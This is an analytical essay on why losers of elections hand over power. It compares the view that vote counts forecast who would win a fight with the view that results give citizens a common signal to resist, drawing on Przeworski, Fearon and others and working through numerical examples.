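# Elections as a Substitute for Fighting, and What Automated Force Does to That Idea

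## What the claim says and what it takes to enforce an election

Elections are a way to choose rulers and to remove them. Turnover, the replacement of one set of rulers by another through an election, happens only if the losers hand over their offices, and the highest office usually comes with command of the armed forces. The lawful transfer of office to the winner, including command of the soldiers, is called constitutional succession. It is odd that people with weapons accept it. One old explanation is that the vote count shows who would win a fight, so there is no need to have one. That explanation assumes that using force takes a great many people, which may not remain true.

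On 24 September 2025, some hours before the final results, President Lazarus Chakwera of Malawi conceded defeat on national television to Peter Mutharika, the man he had beaten in 2020. He said he was conceding out of respect for Malawians' will and for the constitution (Africanews, *Malawi*, 2025), and he pledged a peaceful transfer of power (TimesLIVE, *Malawi's Lazarus Chakwera concedes election defeat to rival Peter Mutharika*, 2025). As president, he was still commander-in-chief of the defence force. Leaving office meant giving up real control. Happy Kayuni, a professor at the University of Malawi, says a new government normally changes the top army and police leadership (Nyasa Times, *Malawi Crowned Shining Model of Democracy in Africa*). Why did Chakwera leave office?

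Custom is a poor explanation for why a beaten president in Southern Africa would leave office. Changing governments by election is not the norm there, according to Chatham House's *Malawi's election result provides lessons for Africa* (2025), and over the longer run it has not been the norm anywhere. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), the political scientist Adam Przeworski looked at some 3,000 elections since 1788. He found that 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful handover between parties after an election as of 2008. Where countries did hold elections regularly, the first change of party took nine elections on average. He thinks rulers hesitate to give up power because defeat can lead to prison, exile or death. A reform-minded Polish communist once told him that the question was not whether the party would lose an election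 but "what we would lose".

Some rulers do try to stay in power after losing an election. Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil, lost in 2022 and plotted a coup to undo the result. A court sentenced him to 27 years, which he is serving at home. His son Flávio narrowly lost the presidential runoff of October 2026, called the result "inexplicable" and said he would seek to annul it (KJZZ, *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term*, 2026). That makes the runoff a disputed election, meaning one in which a major contender openly rejects the announced result or the duty to obey it. Other rulers left more easily that year. In April Viktor Orbán, prime minister of Hungary for 16 years, congratulated the winners and promised to serve "from opposition" (the speech is in Straight Arrow's *Orbán concedes defeat as Magyar claims victory in Hungary's pivotal election*).

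### The claim in three steps

The idea that a count can stand in for a fight breaks down into three steps.

1. Votes reveal numbers. After an honest count, everybody can see roughly how many people stand on each side.
2. Numbers decide fights. If the two sides came to blows, the larger would probably win.
3. So the count makes fighting pointless. The losers can see that they would lose again, at a much higher price.

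Przeworski gives a compact modern version of the claim in his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He writes that voting is "flexing muscles" and that it gives both sides "a reading of chances in the eventual war", but only if people are about equally strong or equally armed.

Malawi's election illustrates the first step. According to the Nyasa Times, Mutharika won 3,035,249 votes and Chakwera 1,765,170, a split of about 63 to 37 between the two. But a count informs people only if they believe it. A Malawian court threw out the 2019 election partly because somebody had used correction fluid on the tally sheets. In Colombia in June 2026, the losing candidate, Iván Cepeda, held out for several days while his campaign questioned the count. According to The City Paper Bogotá's *Iván Cepeda concedes election defeat, Petro begins transition to De la Espriella*, he accepted defeat a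 day after officials said the full scrutiny of ballots matched the preliminary tally by 99.997%.

Some invented figures show how the three steps fit together. Suppose a faction values control of the government at 100 and living peacefully under its rivals at 30. A fight would do it 20 worth of damage whoever wins, and it gets nothing if it loses. It then prefers to fight when 100 times its chance of winning, minus 20, is more than 30, that is, when it thinks its chance is above 50%. Before the election, both factions may put their own chances at 60%. These estimates add up to 120%, so they can't both be right, but each faction would rather fight. Then the vote splits 63 to 37. If the loser now puts its chance at 37%, fighting is worth 17 to it and peace is worth 30, so it accepts the result.

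The same arithmetic shows two ways the argument can fail. Suppose the loser expects prison, so that peace under its rivals is worth 5 instead of 30. It now fights, even though it believes the count and expects to lose. This is the Polish communist's worry. Or suppose the army is still loyal to the loser and would decide a war. The loser's chance of winning was 60% before the vote and is still 60% after it, because the count didn't measure military strength. Przeworski allows for this failure of step two, writing that once waging war becomes a technical profession, votes no longer indicate who would win.

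### Why losers obey, and why they should

People who repeat the line about counting heads often confuse the question of why losers and sitting rulers obey a result with the question of why they ought to. The first calls for an explanation and the second for a justification, and an answer to one need not answer the other. A mugger's threat explains why the victim hands over a wallet, but it doesn't give the mugger a right to it.

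Chakwera's concession included both. He justified it by appealing to the will of the citizens and to the constitution. Semafor's *Malawi President Chakwera concedes victory to Peter Mutharika* (2025) also quotes him as saying that Mutharika had an "insurmountable lead", which is a fact about Chakwera's prospects. It is hard to tell from a speech which of these moved him, since a president who left out of fear would probably make the same one. Gustavo Petro, Colombia's outgoing president, whose side had just lost, likewise cited an oath to peace and wrote that he would not lead his people into violence.

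If enough officers believe they have a duty to obey the winner of an election, that belief helps explain why they obey, whether or not it is correct. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, the political scientist James Fearon (2006) lists this sense of duty as one of two motives people may have for defending elections. The other is that they expect to be worse off under a dictator. He also warns against relying on the good character of rulers, because when political competition is bitter, almost any faction can persuade itself that keeping the other side out is right.

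In the 1999 essay, Przeworski doubts that taking part in a vote creates an obligation to respect its outcome, and he says he knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. He had found no such evidence by 1999, which doesn't show that the effect is absent. He treats whether losers ought to comply and whether they do as separate questions. If vote counts stopped predicting who would win a fight, losers would have one less reason to give way, but whether they ought to would remain an open question.

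### Minimalist democracy

Minimalist democracy requires only that rulers win and lose office in competitive elections. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (2006) defined it by "a competitive struggle for the people's vote" in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942. The philosopher Karl Popper gave its standard defence, that elections let people get rid of a government "without bloodshed".

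The definition is deliberately minimal and contains no promise of justice, equality or good policy. Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls conceptions that add such promises maximalist. Even the minimal definition requires that people can speak, organise and trust whoever runs the vote, because elections are not competitive otherwise. Schumpeter included the power to evict a government as well as to install one, and he ruled out "competition by military insurrection" as a way of winning office. He also considered spontaneous public revolts that upset a government to be contrary to the spirit of the method, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the method depends on a threat of revolt.

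In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), Popper divided states into those whose people can remove the government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot, and he dismissed "Who should rule?" as the wrong question. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he accepted that majorities may be wrong and claimed no right of the people to rule. He based his defence of democracy instead on the evil of dictatorship, which he took to be certain. This is a fairly strong justification, but it does not explain why a ruler who commands an army would leave peacefully, even though everyone is better off if he does.

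### Whose cooperation coercion needs

A beaten president might leave office because he would need many people's help to stay. He would need soldiers outside the electoral commission and a colonel willing to send them there. He would also need people to find out where the opposition's organisers sleep and to fuel the trucks, and most of the country would have to go to work the next morning as usual. This is mass force, meaning coercion that needs the willing work of many people as soldiers, police, informers or rebels, any of whom can refuse.

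The people who carry the weapons have the most obvious veto. Troops can stay in barracks, shoot over people's heads or change sides. Popper mentions the extreme case, the Roman legions, who made emperors by acclamation for as long as the legions were strong. Soldiers, police or officials defect when they refuse to carry out a ruler's orders or go over to the other side.

Far fewer people give orders than carry them out, so a handful of refusals among commanders can be enough to stop an order. A general can refuse outright, or ask for the order in writing and wait. This is presumably one reason incoming governments in Malawi want their own people at the head of the army and police.

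The next group is the people who supply and inform: drivers, paymasters, radio operators, clerks, informers, and those who count the votes. During Malawi's 2025 count, the police accused data-entry clerks of trying to manipulate the figures, according to Radio Generation Kenya's *Mutharika news*. A clerk who is able to falsify a tally can also refuse to do it. Information also matters because, as Przeworski argues in the 1999 essay, rulers learn from elections who would mutiny and over what, while dictators need secret police to find this out.

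The last group merely complies, by paying taxes, obeying the curfew and turning up for work. One person's refusal has almost no effect, but a hundred thousand refusals can bring a country to a standstill. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who beat both Bolsonaros, first became known as the leader of a metalworkers' union whose strikes helped to end Brazil's dictatorship in the 1980s.

People whose cooperation is needed have a veto, which they can use for or against democracy. A general who can refuse to obey a usurper can just as easily refuse to obey an elected president, and officials can cancel an election as well as protect one. In the 2024 essay, Przeworski recalls that Algeria's second round of parliamentary voting in early 1992 never took place because the Islamists looked likely to win.

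### Self-enforcing rules and common knowledge

Most rules have an enforcer. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court, and the court can send bailiffs. A ruler who refuses to leave can't be removed this way, because the bailiffs work for him. Fearon treats the promise to hold elections as a contract that no third party within the country can make a ruler keep. If the promise is to last, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that all parties keep it because it is in their interest. Driving on the right is self-enforcing, because nobody needs a policeman to keep them on the right when everyone else is already there.

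A self-enforcing rule depends on what people expect of each other, which makes it difficult to refuse an order. Suppose thirty soldiers are ordered to clear a square full of protesters, and all of them think the order is wrong. The operation collapses if ten refuse, but a soldier who refuses alone faces a court martial while the rest advance. Even if each man has heard in private that most of the others agree with him, he can't be sure that they have heard it too, or that they would count on him to refuse. So all thirty may advance, though none of them wants to.

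They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to the whole platoon creates common knowledge because each man hears it and sees the others hearing it, whereas thirty private conversations would not. An official election result read out on national radio works the same way, as does a date for the next election that everybody has known for years. Fearon builds his model of citizens and rulers around the same problem. Protesting is risky or burdensome, and it removes the ruler only if enough people join, so a citizen who expects nobody else to turn out has no reason to go.

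### The competing positions

Scholars disagree about what enforces election results. In the forecast view, a vote count predicts who would win a violent contest, so the losers have no reason to start one. In the signal view, elections give all citizens a public signal, at the same moment, of when others will also resist. Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), the published version of the earlier draft, sets out this view formally. In the turn-taking view, rivals accept defeat because they expect to win later, whether or not citizens could rebel. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) models elites who share power through elections without any threat of popular rebellion. Przeworski's 1999 essay makes both forecast and turn-taking arguments.

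Other theorists deny that elections ever rested on force, and point instead to people's reasons for accepting a fair procedure. Some writers now argue that automated force would remove the reason for holding elections. Automated force means weapons, policing and surveillance run by machines, with few or no humans able to refuse.

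## Elections as a forecast of who would win a fight

The comparison of voting to fighting goes back at least to James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who had served in the government of India and later became a judge. His *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, which appeared as newspaper articles between November 1872 and January 1873 and as a book that March, attacked the philosopher John Stuart Mill. As Stephen read him, Mill hoped that discussion would replace compulsion in politics. Stephen thought parliamentary government was still compulsion, in a milder form, because the two sides agree to test their strength by counting heads instead of breaking them. In his view, the minority gives way because it sees that it is outnumbered, whether or not it has been convinced that it is wrong.

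Stephen didn't mean this as praise. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to a modern edition of the book, he took from Thomas Hobbes the belief that social order depends on force. He thought universal suffrage would cut political power into little bits, and that whoever swept the most bits into one heap would govern the rest. "The strongest man in some form or other will always rule," he wrote. He asked himself what he would replace universal suffrage with and answered "Nothing", because he saw no way of stopping it.

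The French mathematician Condorcet had made a similar claim almost ninety years earlier. His 1785 essay on majority decisions is famous for proving that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. But he explained why societies had adopted majority rule differently. In a passage that Przeworski quotes, he wrote that people had found it necessary, for the sake of peace and the general good, to place authority where the force lay. This is a guess about history, and he names no society in the passage that reasoned this way. It still carries some weight, because his theorem suggested a more flattering explanation and he didn't use it.

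I think John Locke, who wrote even earlier, is a weak source for this idea. In section 96 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that a community is one body and has to move where "the greater force" carries it, and he identified that force with the consent of the majority. The comparison comes from mechanics, and his argument is about what people bind themselves to when they agree to form a community. It would be just as strong if the majority were unarmed and certain to lose a fight.

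The modern slogan often claims only that voting does less harm than fighting, which is weaker than Stephen's claim. In *Democracy*, a speech to the Federal Bar Association, the American judge Learned Hand (1932) asked his listeners to agree with "Dean Inge" (William Ralph Inge, the dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London) that counting heads was not an ideal way to govern, but "at least it beats breaking them". That would be true even if the count were a terrible guide to who would win a fight, since drawing lots also beats breaking heads. Explaining why an armed loser obeys requires Stephen's stronger claim that the count measures strength.

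An election can forecast who would win a fight only if the people who vote are roughly the people who could fight. James Bryce, a British jurist and politician, made this condition part of his definition of democracy. In *Modern Democracies* (1921), he described a government in which the majority of qualified citizens rules, and those citizens are the great bulk of the inhabitants, say three-quarters, so that their physical force "coincides (broadly speaking) with their voting power". Przeworski italicizes that last clause when he quotes it. Where only one adult in twenty can vote, even a unanimous vote doesn't show how the other nineteen would fight.

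### Two messages in one result

Przeworski starts with people who have heard all the arguments and still disagree, so some of them will have to act against their own judgement. He holds that the authority to coerce them comes from "the sheer force of numbers", not from the quality of the arguments. He describes voting as "flexing muscles" in this context.

In his account, the losers learn from an election result that if they disobey, they are more likely to be beaten than to win. The winners learn that if they cancel the next election, or grab too much while in office, the losers can put up a serious fight. The first lesson explains only why 45% of the country submits to 55%, so the second, which is missing from Stephen, is needed to explain why the 55% don't take everything.

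As the margin grows, the warning to the losers gets stronger and the warning to the winners gets weaker. After a landslide the losers have almost no reason to fight, so the winners have almost nothing to fear. Przeworski reports, from work with several colleagues, that democracies are more likely to fall when one party controls more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. This makes sense if the danger after a landslide comes from the winners, but it would be surprising if only the losers' prospects mattered. I wouldn't rely on it heavily as evidence for the forecast view, though. The turn-taking view predicts the same thing, since a party with no hope of winning next time has less reason to wait, and a party can hold two-thirds of the seats with far fewer than two-thirds of the votes.

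### Why voters might resemble fighters

If both sides could foresee the winner, they would have little reason to fight. *Voting as a Credible Threat* (Londregan and Vindigni 2006) starts from the puzzle of why they fight anyway. In its model, factions that dislike current policy can threaten violence, but they lack common knowledge of whether the other side is rational and of each side's chances in a war. Both can therefore be overconfident at once and fight a civil war that the better information from an election would have prevented.

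Londregan and Vindigni's theory assumes that people who are unusually prone to vote are also unusually prone to fight. They call both acts individually irrational. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely self-interested person will stay at home. That person has even less reason to volunteer for a war, because one extra fighter rarely changes the outcome, the volunteer may die, and those who stay at home enjoy the victory anyway. If the assumption holds, turnout gives a rough indication of how many people would fight for each party, since someone who favours a party but doesn't bother to vote for it probably wouldn't risk their life for it.

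Suppose 90,000 Reds and 110,000 Blues would fight. Each faction knows its own strength but underestimates the other's. The Reds think there are only 60,000 Blue fighters, so they put their own chance of winning at 90 out of 150, or 60%. The Blues think there are only 55,000 Red fighters, so they put theirs at 110 out of 165, or 67%. The two estimates add up to 127%, and both sides are willing to fight.

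Now suppose the Reds and Blues hold an election, and everybody knows that roughly one voter in twenty would fight. The Reds get 1.8 million votes and the Blues get 2.2 million, so the Reds can work out that they face 110,000 fighters, not 60,000. Their estimate of their chance of winning a fight falls to 45%. With the same stakes as in the earlier example, a faction fights only if it puts its chance above 50%, so the Reds accept defeat. The Blues have no reason to fight either, because they have won the government.

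If Londregan and Vindigni are right, an election is a better guide to who would win a fight than an opinion poll of all adults, because the poll also counts people who would stay home from both the election and the war. Say the Reds lead 52 to 48 in the polls, but only 60% of Reds vote while 75% of Blues do. Out of every 100 adults, about 31 vote Red and 36 vote Blue, so the Blues win the election.

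An awkward implication is that making voting easier makes the count a worse forecast of who would win a fight. A fine for not voting, such as Australia's, has the same effect because it brings out people who would never have volunteered to fight. There may still be excellent reasons to have such a law.

The assumed link between voting and fighting is plausible, but I suspect it is fairly weak. Voting takes half an hour and fighting may take your life, so many people who vote would not fight. Age is a bigger problem. In most democracies older people vote at higher rates than younger ones, but wars are mostly fought by the young. A party supported mainly by pensioners would look much stronger in an election than it would be in a fight. Even if the link holds among people of the same age, it could mislead when the parties differ in age.

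### What weapons do to the forecast

So far the examples have assumed that one fighter is as good as another. A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let A be the number of people on the majority's side and B the number on the minority's. Let a and b stand for how effective each side's weapons make each person. The majority's chance of winning is then

p = aA / (aA + bB)

Economists, who call formulas of this kind contest success functions, use them for lobbying and lawsuits as well as wars.

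If the weapons are equal, a and b cancel out, and a vote of 55 to 45 gives the majority a 55% chance of winning a war. Even in this best case for the forecast view, the losers still have a 45% chance. A faction with enough at stake might fight at those odds, depending on how bad the fight would be and how bad life would be under the other side.

If the minority's weapons are ten times as effective, the majority's strength is still 55 but the minority's is 450. The minority's chance of winning is then 450 out of 505, or about 89%, so the side with more votes would probably lose the fight. To become the favourite, the minority needs weapons only slightly more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as effective. After Malawi's 63 to 37 split, the losing side in the election would need weapons about 1.7 times as effective.

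| Effectiveness of the minority's weapons, relative to the majority's | Minority's chance of winning after a 55–45 vote | Vote share the majority needs to be the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45% | more than 50% |
| 2 times | 62% | more than 67% |
| 10 times | 89% | more than 91% |
| 100 times | 99% | more than 99% |

The last column is more damaging to the idea that an election forecasts who would win a fight. If the ruler's side has weapons ten times as good as everybody else's, a vote against him predicts that he would lose only when it passes 91%. Very few elections have removed a ruler with a vote that large.

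A defender of the forecast view could fairly object that this crude formula gives numbers too little weight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed in 1916 that when soldiers can aim at each other, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger side fires more and spreads the incoming fire over more people. Under his rule, the minority in a 55 to 45 split needs weapons about 1.5 times as effective to break even, rather than 1.22 times. But if its weapons are ten times as effective, the minority still wins comfortably, with a strength of 20,250 against 3,025.

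An accurate forecast keeps the peace only if the side with more votes is also the stronger side. If everybody knew about the weapons, they could put the vote totals into the formula with the right values of a and b and correctly predict that the minority would win a fight. The losers of the election would then know that they could overturn it. In that case, Stephen's reasoning gives people a motive to obey whoever is stronger, regardless of who won the election.

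### Engels and Przeworski on professional armies

Friedrich Engels, the co-author of *The Communist Manifesto*, called ballots "paper stones", a phrase Przeworski borrows to describe elections as "conflict without killing". In his 1895 introduction to Marx's *The Class Struggles in France*, Engels wrote that universal suffrage had given the German socialists an accurate measure of their own strength and their opponents'. He also told them to stay off the barricades. Railways could now bring in troops quickly and rifles had improved, so street fighting of the 1848 kind was largely out of date. The socialists therefore knew how many supporters they had, but still expected to lose a fight. Engels saw conscription as part of the answer in those years. As the party grew, more of the young men in the army would be socialists, and the party's numbers would again give it military strength.

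Przeworski concedes that elections stop forecasting who would win a fight once war becomes "professionalized and technical", but he does not say when that happened. The description seems to fit any country with a standing army and heavy weapons, which includes most of the democracies where people repeat the slogan about counting heads. Read strictly, his concession limits the forecast view to militias, lightly armed societies and armies that would split along the same lines as the voters.

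He falls back on the claim that voting still reveals "passions, values, and interests". But he immediately adds that the losers learn "the distribution of force" from elections, which is hard to reconcile with what he has just conceded.

The fallback can be understood by treating the vote as a forecast of unrest instead of victory. In the earlier figures, control of the government is worth 100 and living under one's rivals is worth 30. A ruler who has lost an election may still have an army that would win a war 95% of the time. Fighting is then worth 95 to him, minus the damage. If strikes, desertions and riots would do 40 worth of damage, fighting is worth 55 and he stays. If they would do 70 worth, fighting is worth 25 and he is better off leaving, even though he expects to win. The vote doesn't change his chance of winning, but he can use it to estimate roughly how many people are angry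 and might join the unrest.

This version still holds when armies are professional, at least as long as angry people can do that much damage. Its weakness is different: a ruler with good secret police, or just a competent private pollster, could learn the same things without risking his job. So it explains why election results are useful to know better than it explains why a ruler would agree to be bound by them.

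Przeworski seems to think that this forecast does not fully explain why losers obey. He calls it a miracle that people "who have guns obey those without them", but it would not be a miracle if votes forecast who would win a war. Another of his explanations is that parties would accept even a coin toss if they expected to win often enough in future. That argument belongs to the turn-taking view.

### What else the count leaves out

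Besides weapons, ballots leave out how strongly people feel, where they live, how well organised they are and what allies they might have abroad. A decent general reply in defence of the forecast view is that the count only needs to be more accurate than what the factions believed before. In the Red and Blue example, those beliefs were wrong enough to start a war. Errors that everybody knows about also do less harm, because everybody can allow for them. How well this reply works depends on what the ballots leave out.

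Each person gets one vote, whether they would die for the cause or only slightly prefer it. Suppose that in a country of a million adults, 550,000 mildly prefer the Reds and 450,000 are devoted to the Blues. One in a hundred Reds would fight, and three in a hundred Blues. That gives 5,500 Red fighters against 13,500 Blue ones, and with equal weapons the Blues would win 71% of the time. Londregan and Vindigni answer that devoted people are more likely to vote. If 90% of Blues vote and only 60% of Reds do, the Blues win the election by 405,000 to 330,000. But their 55% share of the vote still understates their 71% chance of winning a fight, because voting takes so much less devotion than fighting.

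Geography is harder to fix, because votes from the whole country go into one total, while wars happen in particular places. A faction with 40% of the national vote might have 90% of the vote in one region, and it may want only to hold that region and leave, not to conquer the capital. Defending home ground is usually easier than attacking someone else's. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the American presidency without appearing on the ballot in most southern states, and eleven southern states then seceded. The more populous side won the war that followed. Anyone could have forecast that from the two populations, but it did not deter the South from seceding. Officials publish results by district, so everybody can see where each side's support is, but seeing this might encourage a would-be breakaway region.

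On organisation, the defender starts in a stronger position. To win a national election, a party has to find candidates, knock on doors and put observers in thousands of polling stations. A party that can do this has membership lists, local leaders and some discipline, all of which would be useful in a war. But Stephen himself wrote that under a military government the qualities of a great soldier make a man a ruler, while in a pure democracy the rulers will be "the wirepullers and their friends", by which he meant party managers. If he was right that the two systems reward different talents, winning an election is only modest evidence that a party would win a war. A party may be very good at canvassing and not know how to hold a bridge. An officer corps is about as well organised as any group in the country but casts only a few thousand votes.

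Foreign help is the hardest problem to answer from inside the view. A foreign government that sends weapons to the minority raises b in the formula without changing B, and the vote gives no warning of it. The best reply is that foreign governments read election results too. They may hesitate to back a side that the vote has just shown to be small, because they would have to keep supporting it after it won. This is persuasive when the foreign government wants a client who can stay in power without its help. If it wants a naval base or an obedient ruler, a client's unpopularity at home may make him more attractive, since he will have nobody else to rely on.

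## Elections as a signal that lets citizens resist together

A vote count could restrain a ruler even if it were useless for predicting a war. Suppose most people in a country dislike their ruler, and he would have to leave office if enough of them protested on the same day. Like the thirty soldiers ordered to clear the square, each person has reason to act only if the others do too. According to the signal view, an election gives them a cue to act together.

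### When one person should join

A citizen might value a successful protest at 2, a failed protest at −1 and staying at home at 0. If p is the chance that enough others join for the protest to succeed, the expected value of protesting is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one third.

The citizen's estimate of p depends on whether she thinks enough people oppose the ruler and whether she thinks they would turn out. Suppose the capital has a million adults, one opponent in ten is willing to march, and the ruler falls if 50,000 people do. A march can then succeed only if at least half the adults oppose him. State television reports that everybody loves the ruler, and she has only a few friends to go by, so she puts the chance that half the adults oppose him at 20%. Even if she were certain that every willing opponent would come, p would be only 20%, so she stays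 at home.

Then the country votes, and the electoral commission announces that the ruler has lost by 60 to 40. Suppose a count like this would come up half the time if most people opposed him, but only 2% of the time if they didn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her estimate of the chance that most people oppose him rises from 20% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.016), or about 86%. She should now march if she thinks there is at least a 39% chance that the willing opponents will turn out, since 39% of 86% is about one third.

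If she had seen the same figures in a leaked opinion poll, she would know that 60% of people oppose the ruler. But a leaked poll, unlike an official result, is not common knowledge, so she would have no new reason to expect them to protest.

This still doesn't guarantee a protest. If people all expect the others to stay home, p is close to zero and each of them is right to stay home too. The 60 to 40 result makes a successful protest possible, but people need another reason to expect a crowd. The obvious one is a rule, known to everybody in advance, that a ruler who loses has to leave.

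In these payoffs, staying at home is worth 0 even when the protest succeeds, although people who stay at home get the new government too. If they also got the full 2, hardly anyone would march, for the same reason that hardly any purely selfish person would volunteer for a war in Londregan and Vindigni's theory. So the 2 has to be something that only participants get, such as pride in having been there, or else people must expect to suffer for staying away.

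### What elections add to the threat of revolt

In his 2006 draft, Fearon asks why citizens who can frighten a ruler into holding elections don't skip the elections and frighten him into governing well. He thinks earlier theories couldn't answer this, and he answers it with a series of models, each adding a difficulty to the one before.

In the basic setup, a ruler receives a fixed revenue every period, gives the citizens as much of it as he likes and keeps the rest. The citizens then decide whether to protest, which is a burden on each protester. The ruler stays in office unless at least k citizens protest, where k is two or more. If he loses office, he gets nothing from then on.

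Fearon first assumes that everybody can see what everybody else receives. In one stable outcome, dictatorship, the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests because nobody expects others to join. Dictatorship remains possible in his later models too, so his theory explains how democracy can last but doesn't predict that it will. In another stable outcome, all the citizens protest whenever the ruler shortchanges any one of them. They can extract only so much this way, because the ruler can always take the whole revenue once and accept being thrown out. If the revenue is 100 each period and everybody values the next period at 90% of the current one, the citizens can get at most 90 per period between them. Keeping 10 every period is then worth 100 to the ruler in total, as much as he could get by taking everything once.

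Fearon argues that people who weren't cheated would still risk protesting because citizens have a collective reputation to protect. They expect that if they let one violation pass, they will never act together again and the ruler will take everything. Protesting is therefore worth it even for someone who gained from the violation. This deals with the free-rider problem in theory, but it is hard to believe in a country of millions, and Fearon himself asks who would notice if one person stayed at home. He suggests treating the "citizens" as organised groups, or assuming that protest becomes less risky as the crowd grows. Once a crowd is big enough to be safe, joining it may even be fun, and he gives Ukraine's Orange Revolution as an example.

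So far, the citizens can enforce the bargain without elections. That changes when each citizen can see only their own share, because the ruler can then cheat people one at a time. The victim can't unseat him alone, and nobody else knows about the cheating. In principle, everyone could join in whenever one person protests. But Fearon proves that if outsiders notice a protest only once it reaches some minimum size above one person, the only peaceful outcome is that the ruler keeps everything.

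He then lets the ruler decide whether to hold an election. Citizens vote for the ruler if they received at least the share they expected, and against him otherwise. Once the totals are out, the ruler either steps down or stays. Citizens can protest if there was no election, and again if the ruler lost and didn't leave. With these additions there is a stable outcome in which the ruler hands out as much as he did when everybody could see everything, holds the vote on time and leaves if he loses.

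Everyone knows when an election is due, so they all notice at once if it isn't held, whatever the ruler has done to them personally. The vote count adds up millions of private experiences that people couldn't otherwise compare. In the published version, Fearon adds that "known rules" matter too, because people need to agree on what counts as a violation. But the rules can be fairly arbitrary. In the draft, he first assumes the ruler must leave unless the vote for him is unanimous, then shows that majority rule can give citizens just as much on average.

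Even a citizen who could unseat the ruler alone would benefit from being able to vote. Suppose she can't see what the ruler did, only how well off she is, which depends partly on luck. If she forgave bad times, the ruler could steal and blame bad luck, so she has to revolt whenever times are bad. Suppose also that the ruler's revenue is 100, the 90% discount is the same as before, and luck is good 80% of the time. In the best outcome Fearon finds, the ruler hands out 72 and the citizen receives 57.6 on average. If a revolt costs her 20 and she revolts in one period out of five, she loses an average of 4 per period, leaving 53.6.

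Now she can announce "leave" or "stay" before she acts. The announcement has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. But if she says "leave" and then does nothing when the ruler stays, later rulers will ignore her and give her nothing. She would therefore carry out the threat, so the ruler steps down and she keeps the full 57.6. Rulers still lose office one period in five, sometimes through bad luck alone, but nobody has to fight. Fearon says the result draws "a line in the sand". A large population needs ballots and an electoral commission to make such an announcement, so it also has to threaten revolt if the ruler doesn't provide them.

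This argument is weakest when fraud is subtle. A ruler who cancels an election gives everybody the same cue, but he might instead bar one candidate this year, pressure a television station the next and inflate the vote count in a few districts. Fearon calls this kind of gradual erosion a common path from democracy to dictatorship, and his example in 2006 was Vladimir Putin's Russia. If citizens can't agree on whether the ruler has cheated, they again have only private information and have trouble acting together.

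Fearon also looks at when countries became democratic. Between 1989 and 1992, the global share of democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 happened outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He thinks it very unlikely that so many countries crossed some threshold of income or equality at the same moment, and more plausible that people saw others coordinate against a dictator and did the same. The timing counts against purely economic explanations but only modestly supports his own. Many dictators also lost their foreign backers when the Cold War ended, which could have produced the same cluster without any copying. He doesn't claim that his models explain the spread.

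### When a bad result makes an incumbent leave

Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, use an even simpler model of elections. In it, nobody gets anything for winning, and the result is only a public signal of how popular the incumbent is. They want a single explanation for why George H. W. Bush left the American presidency after losing and why protesters in Georgia forced out Eduard Shevardnadze after a fraudulent election that his party had officially won.

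Citizens know how much they like the incumbent, but not how much others do. They see an election result that reflects her true popularity, any fraud, and random noise. The incumbent can leave or stay, and if she stays, citizens decide whether to protest. Protest is safer in a larger crowd, and people who dislike her get some satisfaction from it. Those who hate her enough will protest whatever others do, and her firmest supporters never will. The people in between decide based on how many others they expect to protest.

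The incumbent steps down when she expects protest to make staying in office worse for her than leaving. Suppose staying is worth 1 to her if nobody protests, leaving is worth 0.4, and each 1% of potential protesters who turn out lowers the value of staying by 0.01. She then leaves if she expects more than 60% of them to turn out. A worse election result means a larger expected protest, partly because more people dislike her and partly because everybody can now see that they do.

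How this relates to the official rules depends on how many stable patterns of protest there are. If each result leads to only one level of protest, the incumbent leaves when her result falls below a critical value. That value has no particular connection to 50%, and it changes when protesting becomes easier or harder. Little and colleagues call this semi-democratic turnover and put Algeria's cancelled election in this category. The Islamists had won more than twice as many votes as any other party in the first round, but in the model's terms, even that result was not bad enough for the government to make it leave.

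In other conditions, a middling result can lead to either a large protest or a small one, depending on what people expect, as in the capital with 60% opposed. An official threshold of 50% can then determine what they expect. Everybody expects a large protest if the incumbent gets 49% and stays, and nobody expects one if she gets 51%, so she obeys the rule even if she doesn't value it. When expectations depend on the threshold, nearly all the potential protesters will come out or nearly none will, so a loser has little reason to wait and concedes immediately. Under semi-democratic turnover, she is less sure how large the crowd will be and often stays in office until she has seen it.

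The 50% threshold can hold through moderate changes in how difficult or dangerous it is to protest, but not large ones. If protesting becomes difficult or dangerous enough, people will no longer come out in large numbers against someone who got 49% of the vote, even if they expect others to.

The 50% rule is easier to sustain when the election is informative and citizens aren't too polarised. Polarisation matters because the rule works only through people who adjust to what others are doing. People who hate the incumbent will march after almost any result and her admirers won't march after any, so the more people there are at the extremes, the fewer the rule can influence.

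It is less clear how informative the election has to be. In another version of their paper, Little, Tucker and LaGatta claim that the information from elections is "required for peaceful and rule-based alternation of power". They are more careful in the appendix to the 2013 version, where they allow that a threshold can sometimes guide protest even if the result reveals nothing about popularity. In that case people are using the announcement only as a cue to protest together. The claim that information is required is better supported where people could not coordinate without learning something about each other.

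### Autocrats who want an audience

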